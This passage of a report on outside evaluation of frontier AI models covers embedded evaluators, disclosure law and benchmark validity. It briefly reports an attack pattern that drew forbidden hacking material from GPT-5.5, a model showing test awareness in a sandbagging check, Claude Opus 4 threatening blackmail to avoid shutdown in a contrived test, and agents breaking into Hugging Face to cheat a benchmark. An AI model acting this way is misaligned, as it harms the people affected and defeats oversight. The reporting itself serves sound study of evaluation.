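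Government testers can show how much a result depends on the attacker's effort. The UK's AI Security Institute found one attack pattern that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden hacking material across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically. Testing with only simpler prompts might have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

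In its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to state whether they are looking for a model's best performance, comparing models or testing safeguards. It also asks them to report the tools, harness, reasoning setting, number of attempts and budget, and to explain how they looked for cheating, leaked answers, broken tasks, refusals and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

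Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a setup where high scores appeared likely to put its release at risk. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning contained at least moderate signs of treating the task as a possible test, compared with none of the control runs. This is a reason to doubt that the model behaves the same way outside tests, and the scores alone do not show it.

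Governments are also working on common practices for outside tests. One example is the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union.

Outside tests also carry risks. After incidents in third-party hacking tests of its models, OpenAI announced in August that it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Tighter conditions would make such tests safer but could prevent testers from seeing everything a model can do.

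### Evaluators inside the labs

A test just before release shows little about how a lab trained the model or whether the lab follows its own rules. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an Anthropic employee, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document with further voluntary promises. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that these promises include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

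The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about who would control publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The concern about leaks has some basis, since the evaluator METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

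Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

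Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, avoids most of these problems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks at the company and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or protected legal discussions, and normally can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it can't veto a report. METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

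OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assignments are short and narrow:

- **Apollo:** six people will work at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
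- **METR:** its staff will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce:** over six weeks, it will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.
- **Goodfire:** its researchers will analyse what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

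None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can use information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking.

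The OpenAI agreements mainly concern behaviour and safeguards, so they may do little to improve forecasts of capabilities. METR's work at Anthropic has been more useful for forecasting because it included results from models Anthropic had not yet released.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. These summaries can appear in a system card. Companies may redact trade secrets. They report the risks of their own internal use of models to the state's emergency services office, not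 to the public.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet require companies to publish anything. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send detailed reports on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office, but they must publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

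Anthropic uses outside testers under a framework it wrote to comply with the Californian law and the EU code. But the two laws and the code don't require labs to publish the data that forecasters need most: ordinary benchmark scores, the cost of a test and the results from earlier checkpoints.

### Scores and usefulness

In a 2025 call for better tests, Open Philanthropy asked for construct validity, which means that models with higher scores also do better in real work. For *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, and compared test results with whether the code was usable. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use without further work.

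The difference between the two results is more informative than the exact percentage, since the sample was small and newer models are far better. Someone who predicted the test score perfectly would still have been wrong to expect that the projects could use 38% of the code as it was. Unfinished code can still save a programmer time, so the model may have been more useful than the second result suggests.

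Records of everyday use also provide evidence, but they are easy to misread. In a passage reposted by Ftrain, Anthropic compares METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works without human input. Only one in a thousand of these stretches, called turns, lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's tasks involve no human interaction and have no real consequences.

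The two figures also measure different things. METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time the model worked. In GDPval, GPT-5 spent less than five minutes on tasks that took people almost seven hours on average, so in a 42-minute turn a model could do work that would take a person far longer than 42 minutes.

The gap may become harder to close as people use AI in more complicated ways. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results have more sources of variation when a single model becomes a system with tools, and more again when several agents work together.

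### Effects on the public and officials

There is little direct evidence that published evaluations change what people believe. A good study would survey people about their views before and after they read a result, and compare them with people who had not read it. The available cases mostly show that evaluations attract attention.

In one published evaluation, Anthropic gave several models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the result made headlines and came up in Congress, but that most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The test was evidence of what a model might do under contrived pressure, but many readers probably took it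 as a sign of normal behaviour.

In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, went further and took the criticism as proof that the tests were designed to grab headlines.

Public opinion is an even less certain guide. Benchmark scores rose quickly in 2025, yet at the end of the year very few Americans considered technology the country's most important problem. They may not have heard about the scores, or they may have believed them and worried more about other things.

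In 2026, incidents seem to have had more influence than evaluation scores. NPR links the labs' expansion of outside testing to a series of cases in which AI systems acted improperly or unexpectedly. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark.
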